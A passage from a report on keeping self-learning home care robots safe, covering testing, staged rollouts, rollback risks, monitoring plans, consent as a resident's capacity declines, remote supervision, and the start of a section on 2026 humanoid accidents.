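| The mug stays in the gripper | Affected: faster movements pull harder on it | Affected | Affected |
| The robot keeps tablets away from a visiting child | Not affected | Affected: the policy may choose a different place | Affected if tablets can stick or slip |

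Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, classify changes to a self-adaptive system by their effect on its safety and its safety case. Their example is a water heater that adapts its own operation. A follow-up, *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023), restates the categories. Type 0 changes do not affect any safety-critical function, whereas Types I, II and III do. Type I is called "static assurance", which suggests that engineers can complete the safety argument in advance. The scheme also covers changes that the system must assess while running, adding the results to its safety case before it adapts.

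Giving the robot a new voice might be a Type 0 change, provided that the woman can still hear its warnings. If learning to fold towels retrains shared weights, the robot may lose the ability to hold a mug with the right force, even though the change appears to be Type 0. The classification assumes that the adapting system works as intended, so an engineer should test any retraining of shared weights before classifying it as Type 0. These checks are worth doing even when the law does not count the change as a substantial modification.

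### Testing the whole robot again

A regression test repeats an earlier test to check that a change has not broken something that worked before. The tester should run the new policy, the safety filter and the fallback together, as they will run in the home. Suppose a new policy carries a mug with the arm stretched out, but the fallback is still designed to start with the arm folded. The policy may deliver tea correctly and the fallback may pass all its old tests, yet the robot could hit a side table when the fallback takes over.

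If five policies, three filters and two fallbacks are in use, homes could have 30 combinations, each effectively a different robot for safety purposes. Releasing a policy, filter and fallback together as one numbered bundle avoids this. The tester should also try the bundle at both ends of every range of settings that robots may learn.

The tests should include the rare behaviours that matter most, such as stopping for someone who steps into the hall. Even after 60 stops without a failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 5%, so testing these behaviours may take several hundred trials. The tests may also miss faults. *UAMTERS* (2026) addresses this with mutation analysis, in which engineers introduce faults into the software and count how many the tests detect. A manufacturer could plant 20 faults, including a late brake, a loose grip and a person detector that misses someone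 on the floor. If the tests caught 17, the manufacturer would know of three gaps in them before using them to judge a real update.

### Releasing the update to a few robots

Even a good set of tests leaves out most homes, so the manufacturer should first activate an update on a small number of robots. The figures below show the chance that a fault causes at least one incident during each stage, assuming that each robot is used four hours a day and that the fault causes incidents at a constant average rate.

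| Stage | Hours of use | Fault that strikes once in 100 hours | Fault that strikes once in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 robots for a week | 280 | 94% | 3% |
| 100 robots for two weeks | 5,600 | Over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1,000 robots for 30 days | 120,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The first stage will probably expose a gross fault while only ten households are at risk. It will reveal almost nothing about the rarer fault, which would cause about 12 incidents in a month across 1,000 robots. The first ten homes should include some difficult ones, with consent, because ten tidy flats without rugs or children would make the update look safer than it is.

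Engineers can learn sooner by counting events that happen more often than injuries, such as emergency stops. If robots with the old version make an emergency stop once every 50 hours, the same rate would produce about 112 stops in the second stage. A count of 224 would be far outside the normal variation and would justify pausing the release, even if nobody had been hurt. The manufacturer should decide in advance what count will stop the release, because it will be tempted to explain away a bad result once customers are waiting.

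A comparison group helps separate the effect of the update from the effect of the season. In December, more visitors and clutter may cause extra emergency stops whichever version the robots use. Behdin and colleagues describe how Lyft handled a similar problem by alternating between its old and new matching policies. Alternating is less suitable in a home, because residents who have just learned when the robot gives way would have to learn it again every few days. Unless the update repairs a known danger, some households can instead stay on the old version for a month, which gives a comparison without confusing anyone.

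### Why a rollback can fail after a repair

A rollback returns the robot to an earlier version of its software, settings or memory. It is the obvious remedy for a bad update, but it depends on the rest of the robot staying the same.

Suppose that a technician replaces the robot's gripper in November and adjusts the software to suit it. In December an update causes trouble, and the manufacturer restores the October version. To hold a mug of mass m between two fingers, each finger must press with a force of at least

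F = mg / 2μ,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ describes how well the pads grip. With illustrative values of 0.4 kilograms for the full mug and 0.8 for the old pads, F is about 2.5 newtons. The October software presses with 4 newtons, which leaves a comfortable margin. If μ is only 0.4 for the new pads, F is 4.9 newtons, and the restored software drops the tea. Nothing is wrong with the October software or the new gripper, but nobody has tested them together.

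Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that a learned correction may stop working once someone replaces the gripper, that calibration drifts as a robot works, and that restoring software does not repair anything the robot has broken. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (2025) adds that a robot's physical form may change during operation, so its software must track its current configuration.

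A rollback also doesn't change the woman's habits. If she has become used to the new speed, or has stopped watching for the robot, the old version may surprise her. The restored software may also misread notes that the newer version left in the robot's memory.

The manufacturer should therefore keep a list of tested combinations of software and hardware, and the robot should refuse to restore a version that does not match its parts. After the gripper repair, the last approved combination might no longer exist. If so, the robot should stop carrying hot drinks until someone has recalibrated and tested the grip. Nguyen and colleagues also use a replaced gripper as an example. Because the robot's predictions about grasping are uncertain at first, they would allow only small corrections and check them after a few attempts, then permit larger ones as the robot gains experience with the new gripper.

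### Checks before a robot changes itself

Engineers cannot inspect every adjustment that thousands of robots make at home. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the robot accept a change from state s to state s′ only if

s′ ∈ C(s),

where C(s), the admissible region, contains the updates that meet all the requirements for safety. They organise existing research into five layers of protection around this rule. The examples in the table apply the layers to the tea round.

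| Layer | What it requires | Tea round |
|---|---|---|
| Trust region | Each change is small enough to detect and reverse | The speed may rise by at most 0.02 metres per second at a time |
| Verification gate | The changed robot passes a check in simulation or a learned model | The simulated robot stops for a person with a full cup |
| Monotonicity | No protected safety measure gets worse | The gap left after an emergency stop does not shrink |
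| Alignment check | The robot's changing goals still match what its user and operator want | Quick tea does not become more important than a comfortable distance |
| Human envelope | People can pause learning, restore a known good state and lock critical parts | The manufacturer locks the safety filter; the woman can switch off speed learning |

Checking the size of a change first saves computation, because the robot can reject an overly large change without simulating it. However, small changes can still add up to a large one, as the gradual rise in the tea speed shows. The trust region therefore also needs a limit on the total change from the last state that people approved.

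Monotonicity would have stopped the tea habit at its first step, since a faster robot needs more room to stop. Taken literally, it would also forbid a harmless speed increase from 0.10 to 0.12 metres per second. A manufacturer could avoid this by requiring a minimum margin, such as 20 centimetres to spare after an emergency stop, instead of forbidding any loss. That would allow some useful learning, but someone would have to justify choosing 20 centimetres.

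Parts of the scheme exist. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Unitree G1 humanoid that learned to climb stairs with safety limits built into its training. ShieldAgent, a program that turns written policies into rules it can check, detected 90.1% of violations, but these were by software agents, not robots. The survey suggests using similar rules to check proposed updates to robots. Nobody has shown all five layers working together on a home robot. Protection against losing safety skills is also missing, which is a serious gap in any such system.

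RoboSAPIENS, a European research project that began in January 2024, is developing a more concrete version of the verification gate. It builds on an established design for adaptive software, in which a program monitors a system, analyses what has changed, plans an adaptation and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge. *Robotic safe adaptation in unprecedented situations* (Larsen, Ali and colleagues, 2024) adds a step called "Legitimate" between planning and execution.

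If the example robot worked this way, it might detect in June that its wheels were slipping and infer that the hall floor had changed. It could then plan to cross the rug more slowly with a full cup. In the Legitimate step, it would try the plan on a digital twin, a computer model kept up to date with the physical robot, and might also run a cautious experiment in the hall. Larsen and colleagues describe a ship that must steer a zigzag course to gather data, which is safe only with enough room around it. The home robot would also need safe conditions for its experiment, such as an empty hall and a cup of cold water.

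A separate trustworthiness checker monitors the exchanges between the adapting program and the robot, because the plan may have passed its test on false assumptions. The checker does not remove the problem of bad sensor data, which is why Larsen and colleagues put "guarantee" in quotation marks. If a smeared camera hides a child in the hall, the digital twin may show the hall as empty, and the robot may approve a plan that is safe only in an empty hall. Nguyen and colleagues warn of a similar weakness when a robot's model of its own body is out of date, since every simulated check then tests a different robot from the one in the home.

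The project was still in its early phase in July 2025, according to *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025). A month later, *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) reported that the partners planned to fit the adaptation loop to a mobile base from PAL Robotics. *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026) describes four robots available to the project, including a fleet that must navigate around moving obstacles. The industrial cases may show that the extra step is practical, but it is easier to clear space for an experiment in a factory than in the hallway of someone's home.

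### Measuring the robot over months

A robot can pass every check and still get slowly worse, so Nguyen and colleagues propose four measures of its whole history. Suppose the robot completes 95% of its tea rounds before the rug arrives, 70% in the week it arrives, and 80%, 88% and 94% in the following three weeks.

The adaptation rate is 1/Δ, where Δ is the time the robot takes to regain nearly all its earlier performance. If "nearly all" means 95% of the old level, the target is about 90%, and the robot reaches it after three weeks. Its adaptation rate is therefore one third per week. The transient cost adds up what the robot lost on the way:

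25 + 15 + 7 + 1 = 48 percentage points.

At seven tea rounds a week, that is equivalent to 3.4 failed trips. The measure treats a mug left in the kitchen and a mug spilled on the floor as the same loss, so a safety assessor would have to count spills separately.

The forgetting rate is the average drop from the robot's best past performance on each skill. If the robot has lost one point at carrying tea, none at fetching tablets and 17 at stopping for people, the average is only six. This largely obscures the loss that could injure someone, so the results for each skill need to be shown as well. The safety-regression rate is the share of learning steps after which the robot is outside its admissible region. Two such steps in 50 give a rate of 4%, but the rate does not measure how dangerous they were or how long they lasted.

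Nguyen and colleagues know of no benchmark designed for robots that keep changing themselves in this way. They think engineers could build one largely from existing simulators and datasets by adding controlled changes to the home and the robot's body. Until one exists, a manufacturer can calculate the measures for its own robots, but buyers have little basis for comparing the results with a competitor's.

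### Permission that lapses and plans agreed in advance

Under *ARC*, each permit, or grant, covers one robot, one type of task and one site. Permission to bring tea in a person's flat would not extend to handling tablets there or to bringing tea at their daughter's house. A grant starts as provisional and becomes "earned" after enough supervised use. If the robot later misses its targets, the grant is suspended automatically and the robot drops one level of autonomy.

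For a robot that works near residents in a care home, the proposed test is at least 400 supervised hours, no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours and correct use of its fallback steps at least 98% of the time. It must also have no unresolved incident involving a minor injury, a near miss or anything worse. At the minimum of 400 hours, the robot may need only one intervention. That sounds strict, but a robot that really needs one every 200 hours, twice the permitted rate, would still have a 41% chance of passing:

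P(0 or 1 intervention) = e⁻²(1 + 2) ≈ 0.41.

Even 400 hours without an injury would rule out only an injury rate above about one in 133 hours. *ARC* acknowledges that its thresholds are proposals that have not been empirically validated, and says that evidence from an institution does not justify use in a private household. So someone would have to supervise the robot in the flat, and at four hours a day the required 400 hours would take 100 days. If the count restarted with every monthly update, the robot would reach only 120 hours each time and never qualify.

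The lapsing grant is still a useful idea, because the robot loses some of its freedom unless recent records support keeping it, whereas with an ordinary certificate it keeps working until someone notices a problem. The proposal was open for comment until 30 November 2026 and has no legal force.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, already approves some changes before they are made. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell an AI-enabled device. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan describes the intended modifications and how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assesses their effects. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer does not have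 to submit a new application for each change it covers, though some modifications still require one. According to the National Law Review, FDA issued the first version of its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

A feeding arm that counts as a medical device might use this route. The example robot could not, but its manufacturer could write a similar plan. The plan might cover a new grasping model every three months and a learned speed of 0.2 to 0.4 metres per second for carrying a full cup. For each change, the manufacturer would describe the tests, the results needed for release and what could go wrong. A learned speed of 0.5 metres per second would fall outside the plan and need a new assessment.

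A plan for future updates is useful mainly because it commits the manufacturer to a standard of evidence before it has an update to sell. Such a plan cannot cover changes that nobody foresaw, and one that is unusually broad could let the manufacturer change almost anything. The FDA can refuse a plan like that for a medical device. For an ordinary home robot in the United States, the plan's value depends on whether a retailer, an insurer or an independent assessor insists on seeing it.

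### How much a month of use can show

Monthly updates leave little time to gather evidence about rare injuries. If 1,000 robots work four hours a day for 30 days, they log

1,000 × 4 × 30 = 120,000 hours.

If 1,000 robots each run four hours a day for a month without injuring anyone, the rule of three supports a claim of no more than one injury in 40,000 hours. At that rate, the 1,000 robots would hurt about 36 people a year. To support a claim of one in 100,000 hours, they would have to run the same version for 75 days without an injury, or the manufacturer would need 2,500 robots to do it in a month. On a strict view, the count starts again with each update.

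Updating every three months would help, since 1,000 robots would then log 360,000 hours on each version, which could support a claim of at most one injury per 120,000 hours. But delaying the repair of a known fault to collect cleaner evidence would not be worthwhile. A manufacturer can release urgent repairs, which should change as little as possible, separately from new skills, which can wait for a less frequent release.

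A private habit is much harder to assess. One robot working four hours a day gathers 1,460 hours in a year. If nobody is injured in that time, the record rules out only an injury rate above about one in 490 hours. The evidence about carrying tea is weaker still, because the robot spends only a few minutes a day doing it. For a habit that affects one trip a day, a whole year provides 365 trials and rules out only a scald rate above about one in 122 trips. A single household can't build a strong enough record, because the woman's walking, her visitors and the robot's other habits will change long before there are enough trials.

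### What evidence can carry over

Reassessing a robot from scratch after every update is cautious but often unnecessary, because some earlier safety evidence still applies. For example, crash tests of the robot's padding remain valid when only its voice changes. Whether evidence carries over depends on which claim it supports and which assumptions the change has altered.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend writing these assumptions down as contracts between parts of the system. A contract states the conditions under which a part should work and what it should then deliver. The contract for the example robot's filter might require a distance reading every 50 milliseconds and braking of at least 0.4 metres per second squared with a full cup. Under those conditions, the filter must keep the robot far enough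 away to stop. The old evidence about the filter still applies if a new policy leaves those conditions intact, but not if the update slows the readings to one every 200 milliseconds.

Zheng and colleagues want engineers to give contracts version numbers and revise them along with the model, the training data, the operating conditions and the evidence from use. Engineers could then update a safety case built on these contracts each month without starting again, and could see when a claim had lost its support, as with the tea claims after the rug arrived. The paper is a research agenda and lists certification over a system's whole life as an unsolved problem. Nguyen and colleagues likewise find that robot safety standards offer no clear way to recertify a machine that keeps changing.

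Injury rates are the most difficult evidence to transfer, because they depend on the whole robot and the people around it. One compromise is to give hours from earlier versions a reduced weight w:

useful hours = new hours + w × old hours.

Suppose that 11 earlier monthly versions together logged 1,320,000 hours without an injury, the current version has added another 120,000 injury-free hours, and w is the fraction of the earlier hours that counts toward the current version's record. If w is zero, the record supports a limit of one injury in 40,000 hours. If w is 0.25, the limit is one in 150,000, and if w is one, which assumes that nothing important has changed, it is one in 480,000. All three calculations use the same robot behaviour, so the result depends heavily on a judgment about how similar the versions are. The manufacturer should have to defend that judgment before it sees the new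 results, and an independent assessor should be able to reject it.

Engineers can partly test how similar the old and updated versions are by giving both the same recorded situations and comparing the movements they propose. If the movements differ only when the robot is holding a towel, there is some reason to keep relying on the old safety evidence about handling tea. But agreement in 10,000 ordinary moments is weak evidence that the versions would respond alike to a child running into the hall, so the comparison should include staged emergencies.

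If robots store learned habits as settings, evidence from one robot can apply to others. When 1,000 robots run the same policy and differ only in carrying speed, between 0.2 and 0.4 metres per second, tests across that range apply to all of them, and an incident in one home is a warning for the rest. If each robot has instead retrained its own weights, the manufacturer has 1,000 different policies, each with evidence from only one household.

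## Supervising the robot in daily use

One household cannot collect enough hours of use to measure how often its robot injures someone, so the people around the robot have to act on smaller signs. By late summer in the example flat, the tea was arriving sooner and the robot was waiting longer before it gave way in the hall. Nobody connected these signs because it wasn't anyone's job.

### Who is placed to notice

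The woman sees the robot more than anyone else does, but she gets used to each small change. Her daughter visits only on Sundays, so she may notice how much faster the robot has become. A carer who visits several homes with the same model can compare the robots. The robot can measure its own speed and distances precisely, but its software may not treat a new rug as a risk. The manufacturer can compare thousands of robots but will not know about the walking frame unless someone reports it or the cameras detect it.

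*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots and sensors for older people's care, contrasts care homes with private homes. A care home usually has staff on site, who make scheduled rounds and know whom to call when something goes wrong. A private home has no such staff, and relatives or carers may go a long time between visits. A monitoring plan for a private home therefore has to work when the resident is alone.

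The review recommends tracking a few measures that matter to residents and staff, and going over them regularly with caregivers. These measures include near misses, false alarms per day and the time a robot takes to recover from a fault. The review draws on earlier studies of care robots but does not test whether following these recommendations prevents injuries.

### A short monitoring plan

The plan needs a baseline, a record of how the robot normally behaves over its first few weeks in a tested state. Like the last approved value of a learned setting, the baseline should stay fixed until someone approves a new one. Otherwise, slow changes would go unnoticed.

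The numbers in this table are illustrative weekly counts for the example robot.

| Event | What to record | Baseline | What triggers a check | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with a person that the task did not require | Force, place, load | 0 | Any contact | The family checks on the woman that day; the manufacturer examines the record |
| Near contact, under 30 centimetres while moving | Distance, speed, who was there | 2 | 6 in a week, or 24 in eight weeks | The family looks for changes in the hall; the manufacturer checks learned settings |
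| Emergency stop | Cause, speed, load | 1 | 4 in a week | The manufacturer |
| Refusal | Request and reason | 3 | 8 in a week, or none for two weeks | The family asks what the woman wanted; the manufacturer checks the rule |
| Correction by the user, such as "slower" or a push on the arm | Words or gesture, and the task | 4 | 9 in a week, or none for two weeks | The daughter or carer watches a tea round |

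The triggers have to allow for chance. If near contacts occur at random and average two a week, six or more will occur in about one week in 60 even if nothing has changed. Together, the four weekly triggers for near contacts, stops, refusals and corrections would cause three or four false alarms a year, which a family can probably tolerate. Lower triggers would detect problems sooner but cause more false alarms, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues warn that people may disable a system whose alerts add to their workload.

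A weekly trigger can easily miss a modest rise. If near contacts went from two a week to three, only about one week in 12 would reach the trigger of six. The eight-week total helps because three a week adds up to 24, compared with the 16 the baseline predicts, and a total that high would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. The family should also adjust the counts for how much the robot is used, since a robot that makes twice as many trips at Christmas will probably have more near contacts.

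Two of the triggers respond when people stop giving feedback. If the woman used to correct the robot four times a week and has not corrected it for two weeks, it may have learned her wishes, or she may have stopped watching it. The log doesn't show which, so someone has to check in person. A family member should also tell the manufacturer when furniture, regular visitors or the woman's walking change, because these changes may explain a rise in the counts before anyone changes the software.

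Each alert should go to a named person, with a deadline for responding. Until that person responds, the robot should go back to its last approved settings and stop carrying hot drinks, which is only a small inconvenience to the woman if the alarm is false. The robot should keep the record even when the cause seems obvious, since investigators may need it later.

### Who may pause, undo or reset

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues want future care robots to have published "adaptation budgets", a safe way to return to earlier behaviour, and separate permissions for residents, families and staff. The robot would log each time someone enabled, paused or reversed its personalisation. Residents and caregivers could also see when the robot is uncertain and how its behaviour has changed.

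The review leaves the size of a budget to developers. One way to set it for the tea round is to combine the changes that use up the same safety margin:

budget used = |v − 0.3| / 0.1 + |g − 1.0| / 0.4,

where v is the speed with a full cup in metres per second and g is the distance in metres at which the robot gives way. At a speed of 0.35 and a distance of 0.8, the robot has used half its budget on each, and it must stop learning until someone reviews the changes. By autumn the example robot had reached 0.5 and 0.6, which is three times the whole budget. Separate limits on speed and distance would have allowed the robot to reach the end of both ranges at once.

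The people around the robot then need separate powers to pause it, undo a change and reset it. Pausing temporarily stops movement or learning. Undoing removes one learned change, such as the faster tea, and a reset removes everything the robot has learned in the home. A reset is the simplest remedy to explain, but it discards useful lessons, such as which cupboard the grandchild can reach. The earlier rules on who may loosen a limit still apply.

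| Person | Pause | Undo one habit | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | At any time | Yes | Yes, after confirming |
| Authorised family member | At any time | Yes, and the resident is informed | With the resident's agreement |
| Visiting carer | At any time | During the visit, until the family reviews it | No |
| Manufacturer | If it learns of a danger | If the habit is outside the tested range | With notice, unless the danger is urgent |

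The controls also have to work for the person who needs them. According to the review, speech recognition still performs worse with older people's voices in noisy homes, especially when speech is hesitant or monotone. The robot may not respond to a woman who calls "stop" over the television, so she needs a physical button within reach. Pausing the robot's movement should leave its medicine reminders on unless she turns them off separately.

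### When the resident's capacity declines

Suppose that in November the woman begins to have days when she does not recognise the robot. In January she agreed to have it, but Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues point out that consent is rarely a one-time event, because people's cognition changes, staff rotate and relatives come and go. For laboratory trials they recommend plain-language consent, repeated checks and procedures that account for a person's capacity to decide. A family can follow the same approach at home.

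The user's capacity to make decisions may vary with the decision and the time of day. She may know whether she wants tea but be unable to weigh up whether a company's staff should see inside her bedroom. The family should therefore not transfer all her powers over the robot at once. She should keep the power to stop the robot, refuse its help and send it away, even when she cannot explain why. Pushing the robot's arm away or turning her head from it should count as a refusal.

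Loosening limits, admitting new users and allowing remote access could expose her to more danger, so someone with legal authority to act for her can take over those decisions. That person should follow the wishes she expressed earlier, which is easier if the family asked her in January what she would want. The robot should also stop learning from her thanks and her calm, because a frightened person may stand still and the software could mistake that for comfort.

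The field studies in the review found that older people often put independence and dignity first, even at some risk, while families sometimes prefer closer monitoring than the resident wants. A daughter who wants a camera in every room may be thinking mainly of her own peace of mind. A carer or doctor with no stake in the decision could review the monitoring with the daughter and the resident every month, and after any illness or hospital stay.

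### Relying on the robot too much

A robot can make a home less safe if it is reliable enough that people drop their other precautions. In the earlier example of medicine reminders, the woman missed about two of 60 doses a month. If her daughter phones after breakfast and supper and catches four out of five of those misses, the woman misses about two doses in five months. If the daughter then decides the robot is enough and stops phoning, the woman goes back to missing about two doses a month, five times as many, even though the robot works as well as before.

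People's trust may also depend on things that have little to do with safety. *Do People Trust Robots that Learn in the Home?* (Moorman and Gombolay, 2022), later retitled *Towards Cognitive Robots That People Accept in Their Home* (2022), proposed studies on this. Participants would either watch a robot learn by trial and error, from demonstrations or from a person's feedback, or get one that had downloaded its skills out of sight. The researchers expected people to trust a robot more if they had watched it learn, and most if it had learned from demonstrations. They expected less trust in a robot that was physically present than in a remote one. They also expected caregivers to be warier than the general public, because mistakes in handling objects or dispensing medicine would seem more real to them.

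These are hypotheses, and the paper does not establish that people trust learning robots. But if Moorman and Gombolay are right that seeing a robot learn makes people trust it more, that trust would weaken supervision. The daughter who spent a weekend teaching the robot to fold towels would trust it more and be less likely to check its grip on the mug, even if the lesson had loosened it.

*Who Owns the Robot?* (Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops about robots that coach people in wellbeing. The 22 participants were visitors to a science festival, women computer scientists and humanities researchers. One feared that users would trust such a robot too much and tell it too many personal details, and others worried that children would become attached to it. Several asked how anyone could know that a robot was safe, and suggested testing it on a wide range of people. The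 participants had seen only a short demonstration or a video, so their answers don't show how people behave after months with a robot.

### Switching off an annoying robot

Users can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring the robot or switching it off. A reminder protects people only if the user acts on it. Menon, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, cites an experiment that showed a link between how acceptably a robot behaves, how much people engage with it and how well it performs its safety tasks. She treats acceptability as a score that falls when the robot interrupts at a bad moment and can recover later. When the score is below what she calls the disengagement threshold, the robot should hold back its routine alerts in the ways described earlier.

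An alert can also fail because the user does not believe it. If the woman is sure that she turned the oven off, she may take a warning that it is on as a fault in the robot. Menon compares this with airline pilots who tried to debug their cockpit automation when it behaved unexpectedly. Showing the woman a picture of the lit oven control might persuade her faster than repeating the warning.

Remedies for the two failures can conflict. Frequent reminders of the robot's limits might discourage over-reliance, but they are the kind of interruption that leads people to switch a robot off. It is better to give information when it affects a decision. Once a month, for example, the screen could show that the robot now carries tea faster than in January and give her the option to keep or undo the change. The monitoring plan should also include a record of when someone silences or switches off the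 robot. If this happens near the time for her tablets, a family member or carer should hear of it promptly so they can remind her.

### Robots used for days in people's homes

Most of the home trials described here were short, and their participants took an active part in controlling the robot. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of the recent trials, in which a 39-year-old man with no movement or sensation below a spinal injury used a Stretch 3, a light wheeled robot with one arm, for 12 days. Sleeves on his forearms picked up faint electrical signals from his muscles when he tried to move his wrists, and software turned these into commands. He carried out 11 tasks, including drinking, wiping surfaces and photographing his aquarium. In the final seven days, each task took about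 2 to 12.5 minutes.

The system needed regular attention. A researcher retrained the software that recognised the man's gestures whenever it got worse, typically twice a day, usually because a sleeve had shifted or its contact with the skin had changed. On one day the man had not slept and seemed to miss several cues. The robot's object detector once mistook a two-coloured cup for its lid, which helped make that attempt 75 seconds slower than steering by hand. He adapted by placing objects where the camera could see them and by asking for a "cup with lid" instead of a "cup". Some of the system's improvement therefore came from what he had learned, which a new or confused user would lack.

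A laser scanner slowed the robot's base near obstacles, but no similar system kept the arm from hitting things. The man watched the arm through the cameras, and a researcher stayed nearby to stop the robot if necessary. Because two attentive people supervised the robot in Yang and colleagues' tests, the results provide little evidence of how safe it would be with neither of them present.

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, describes two similar trials of a feeding robot. In the first, six people with motor impairments used it to eat a meal in a cafeteria, office or conference room. One of them, a co-author with quadriplegia, then used it at home for five days and ten meals, which the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) also reports. The team had listed what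 could go wrong, including the user coughing, the plate shifting, food falling off the fork and the network failing.

Their solution was to let the user pause, go back, retry or redirect the arm at any moment. The software also stopped a movement if the force on the fork exceeded one newton near the face, or four newtons in most other movements. A separate program checked 60 times a second that the force sensor and emergency button were connected, and the arm stopped if half a second passed without an all-clear.

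ICT&Health's *Robotic arm helps paraplegic patient eat independently* reports that the feeding robot was about 80% accurate in the first study and that home conditions such as low light made the second harder. If 80% is the share of bites the robot picked up, a meal of 30 bites would include about six failed attempts. A person who can press "retry" may hardly mind, since most of those failures leave food on the plate. The same failure rate would be unacceptable if the robot were serving hot tea. The system ran for more than 15 hours across the two studies. Even if nobody was hurt, that would rule out only an injury rate above about one every five hours.

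Other home trials have been on the same scale. *FEAST*, a feeding system that users can personalise, spent five days in homes with two community researchers, according to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026). In *Independence in the Home* (2023), Henry, a man with quadriplegia, steered a mobile robot for a week. Every day he repeated one difficult task involving a blanket, a tissue and the rubbish, so that the researchers could track his progress. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes a longer test, with 428 feedings on 22 days over nearly four months, but it took place in a laboratory and the person fed was the able-bodied first author.

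The review by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues describes a three-month study of Pepper, a talking humanoid robot on wheels, in a British care home. Staff used it for about an hour a day, mostly with one resident at a time, and its unreliability and their lack of time limited its use. Pepper provided activities and company, so the study is better evidence about staff workload than about robots that carry hot drinks. Figure's trial covered more homes, but the robots were brought in to do set chores and did not stay with the families.

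Many of the users in these trials were unusually committed. Some helped design the robot, and they could judge what it was doing and intervene. By the end of the year, the woman in the example may be unable to judge what her robot is doing or to intervene. None of these studies followed a robot that kept changing its own behavior for months, so the monitoring plan above is based on reasoning, not a field trial.

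### Supervision from a distance

A remote operator could provide some of the supervision when nobody is in the flat. People have long used teleoperation, which means controlling a robot from elsewhere, with Stretch. *The Design of Stretch* (2021) mentions 21 people, three with disabilities, who used it remotely for kitchen tasks. Remote staff can handle slowly developing dangers well. They might notice tablets within a child's reach, free a robot stuck behind a chair or check that the hall is clear before the tea round begins.

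They are much less useful when someone suddenly steps into the robot's path. For example, if the picture takes 0.2 seconds to reach the operator, the operator takes 0.8 seconds to react, and the command takes 0.2 seconds to return, the total delay is 1.2 seconds. If the robot then brakes at 0.4 metres per second squared to keep a full cup from spilling, it needs the following distances to stop.

| Speed | Travelled during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
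|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.36 m | 0.11 m | 0.47 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.60 m | 0.31 m | 0.91 m |

At the higher speed, a two-second fault in the connection would add another metre. So the robot's own safety filter has to handle anyone who appears at close range, and the robot needs a local fallback for a lost connection, such as setting the mug down. Software that interprets an operator's commands can also add delay. Yang and colleagues accepted a gesture only when at least six of 11 consecutive readings agreed, which took between about a quarter and just under half a second. With some additional smoothing, this reduced the rate of false commands from the man's right hand from 8.3% to 0.5%, which made the delay to genuine commands worthwhile.

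Cameras also give operators a poorer view than they would have in the room. The man in the Stretch trial had trouble judging how far the gripper was from objects until the researchers added a depth view from the robot's wrist and a wide-angle camera. The extra views help prevent collisions but reveal more of the home.

Remote supervision reduces privacy, because an operator may see the woman undressed, her medicines or a visitor who never agreed to be watched. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend showing visible signs when sensors are on, storing data only briefly, obscuring faces and voices in data that leaves the home, and limiting each person's access to what their role requires. In the flat, the woman or her representative could approve each session, exclude the bathroom and see a list of who connected and when. Blurring faces can reduce safety if it hides a frightened expression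 from the operator. The family should also ask whether the company keeps the images to train its models, as 1X does with data from guided sessions unless the owner refuses.

Staffing also limits how well people can supervise robots. Suppose one operator looks after ten robots, and each needs help for six minutes in every hour, at random times. About 26% of the time, more than one robot will need help at once, so at least one will have to wait. A robot that can set its load on a table and wait safely is much easier to supervise than one that has to keep holding a hot mug.

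### Checking a claim of autonomy

When a manufacturer advertises how much its robot does without help, a buyer needs to know what the company counted. Figure's 56%, for example, is a completion rate, not a measure of how many hours a robot can safely work unsupervised.

Even a clearly stated percentage can leave the supervisor's workload unclear. If a robot works four hours a day and is "95% autonomous" by time, a person controls it for 12 minutes. That could be two six-minute sessions to unload a dishwasher or 24 half-minute rescues, which would require someone on call all day. A useful claim therefore includes the hours of operation, the number and length of interventions, how many of them prevented harm, and who counted them. It also specifies whether the trials took place in homes that were new to the robot.

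Shared control makes the count harder. When the Stretch robot travelled between the kitchen and the bedroom in Yang's trial, its software planned the route and helped to steer, but the robot moved only while the man signalled it to go forward. If he signalled a turn in the other direction, his command overrode the software. One company could count such a trip as autonomous navigation, and another as human control throughout. It would be more useful for the woman in the flat to know what the robot would have done if nobody had been signalling.

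## Investigating accidents and assigning liability

After an accident, investigators need to know how much of the robot's behavior was autonomous and how much a person commanded. Published accounts of the 2026 humanoid accidents rarely make this clear, because most are based on a short video and a few statements.

### Humanoids that hit people or ran out of control

In June 2026, a humanoid performing martial arts at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, China, kicked a boy in the stomach. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* identifies the robot as a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree. Citing Shanghai Daily, it reports that the boy was not seriously hurt and that his mother thought the staff reacted slowly.

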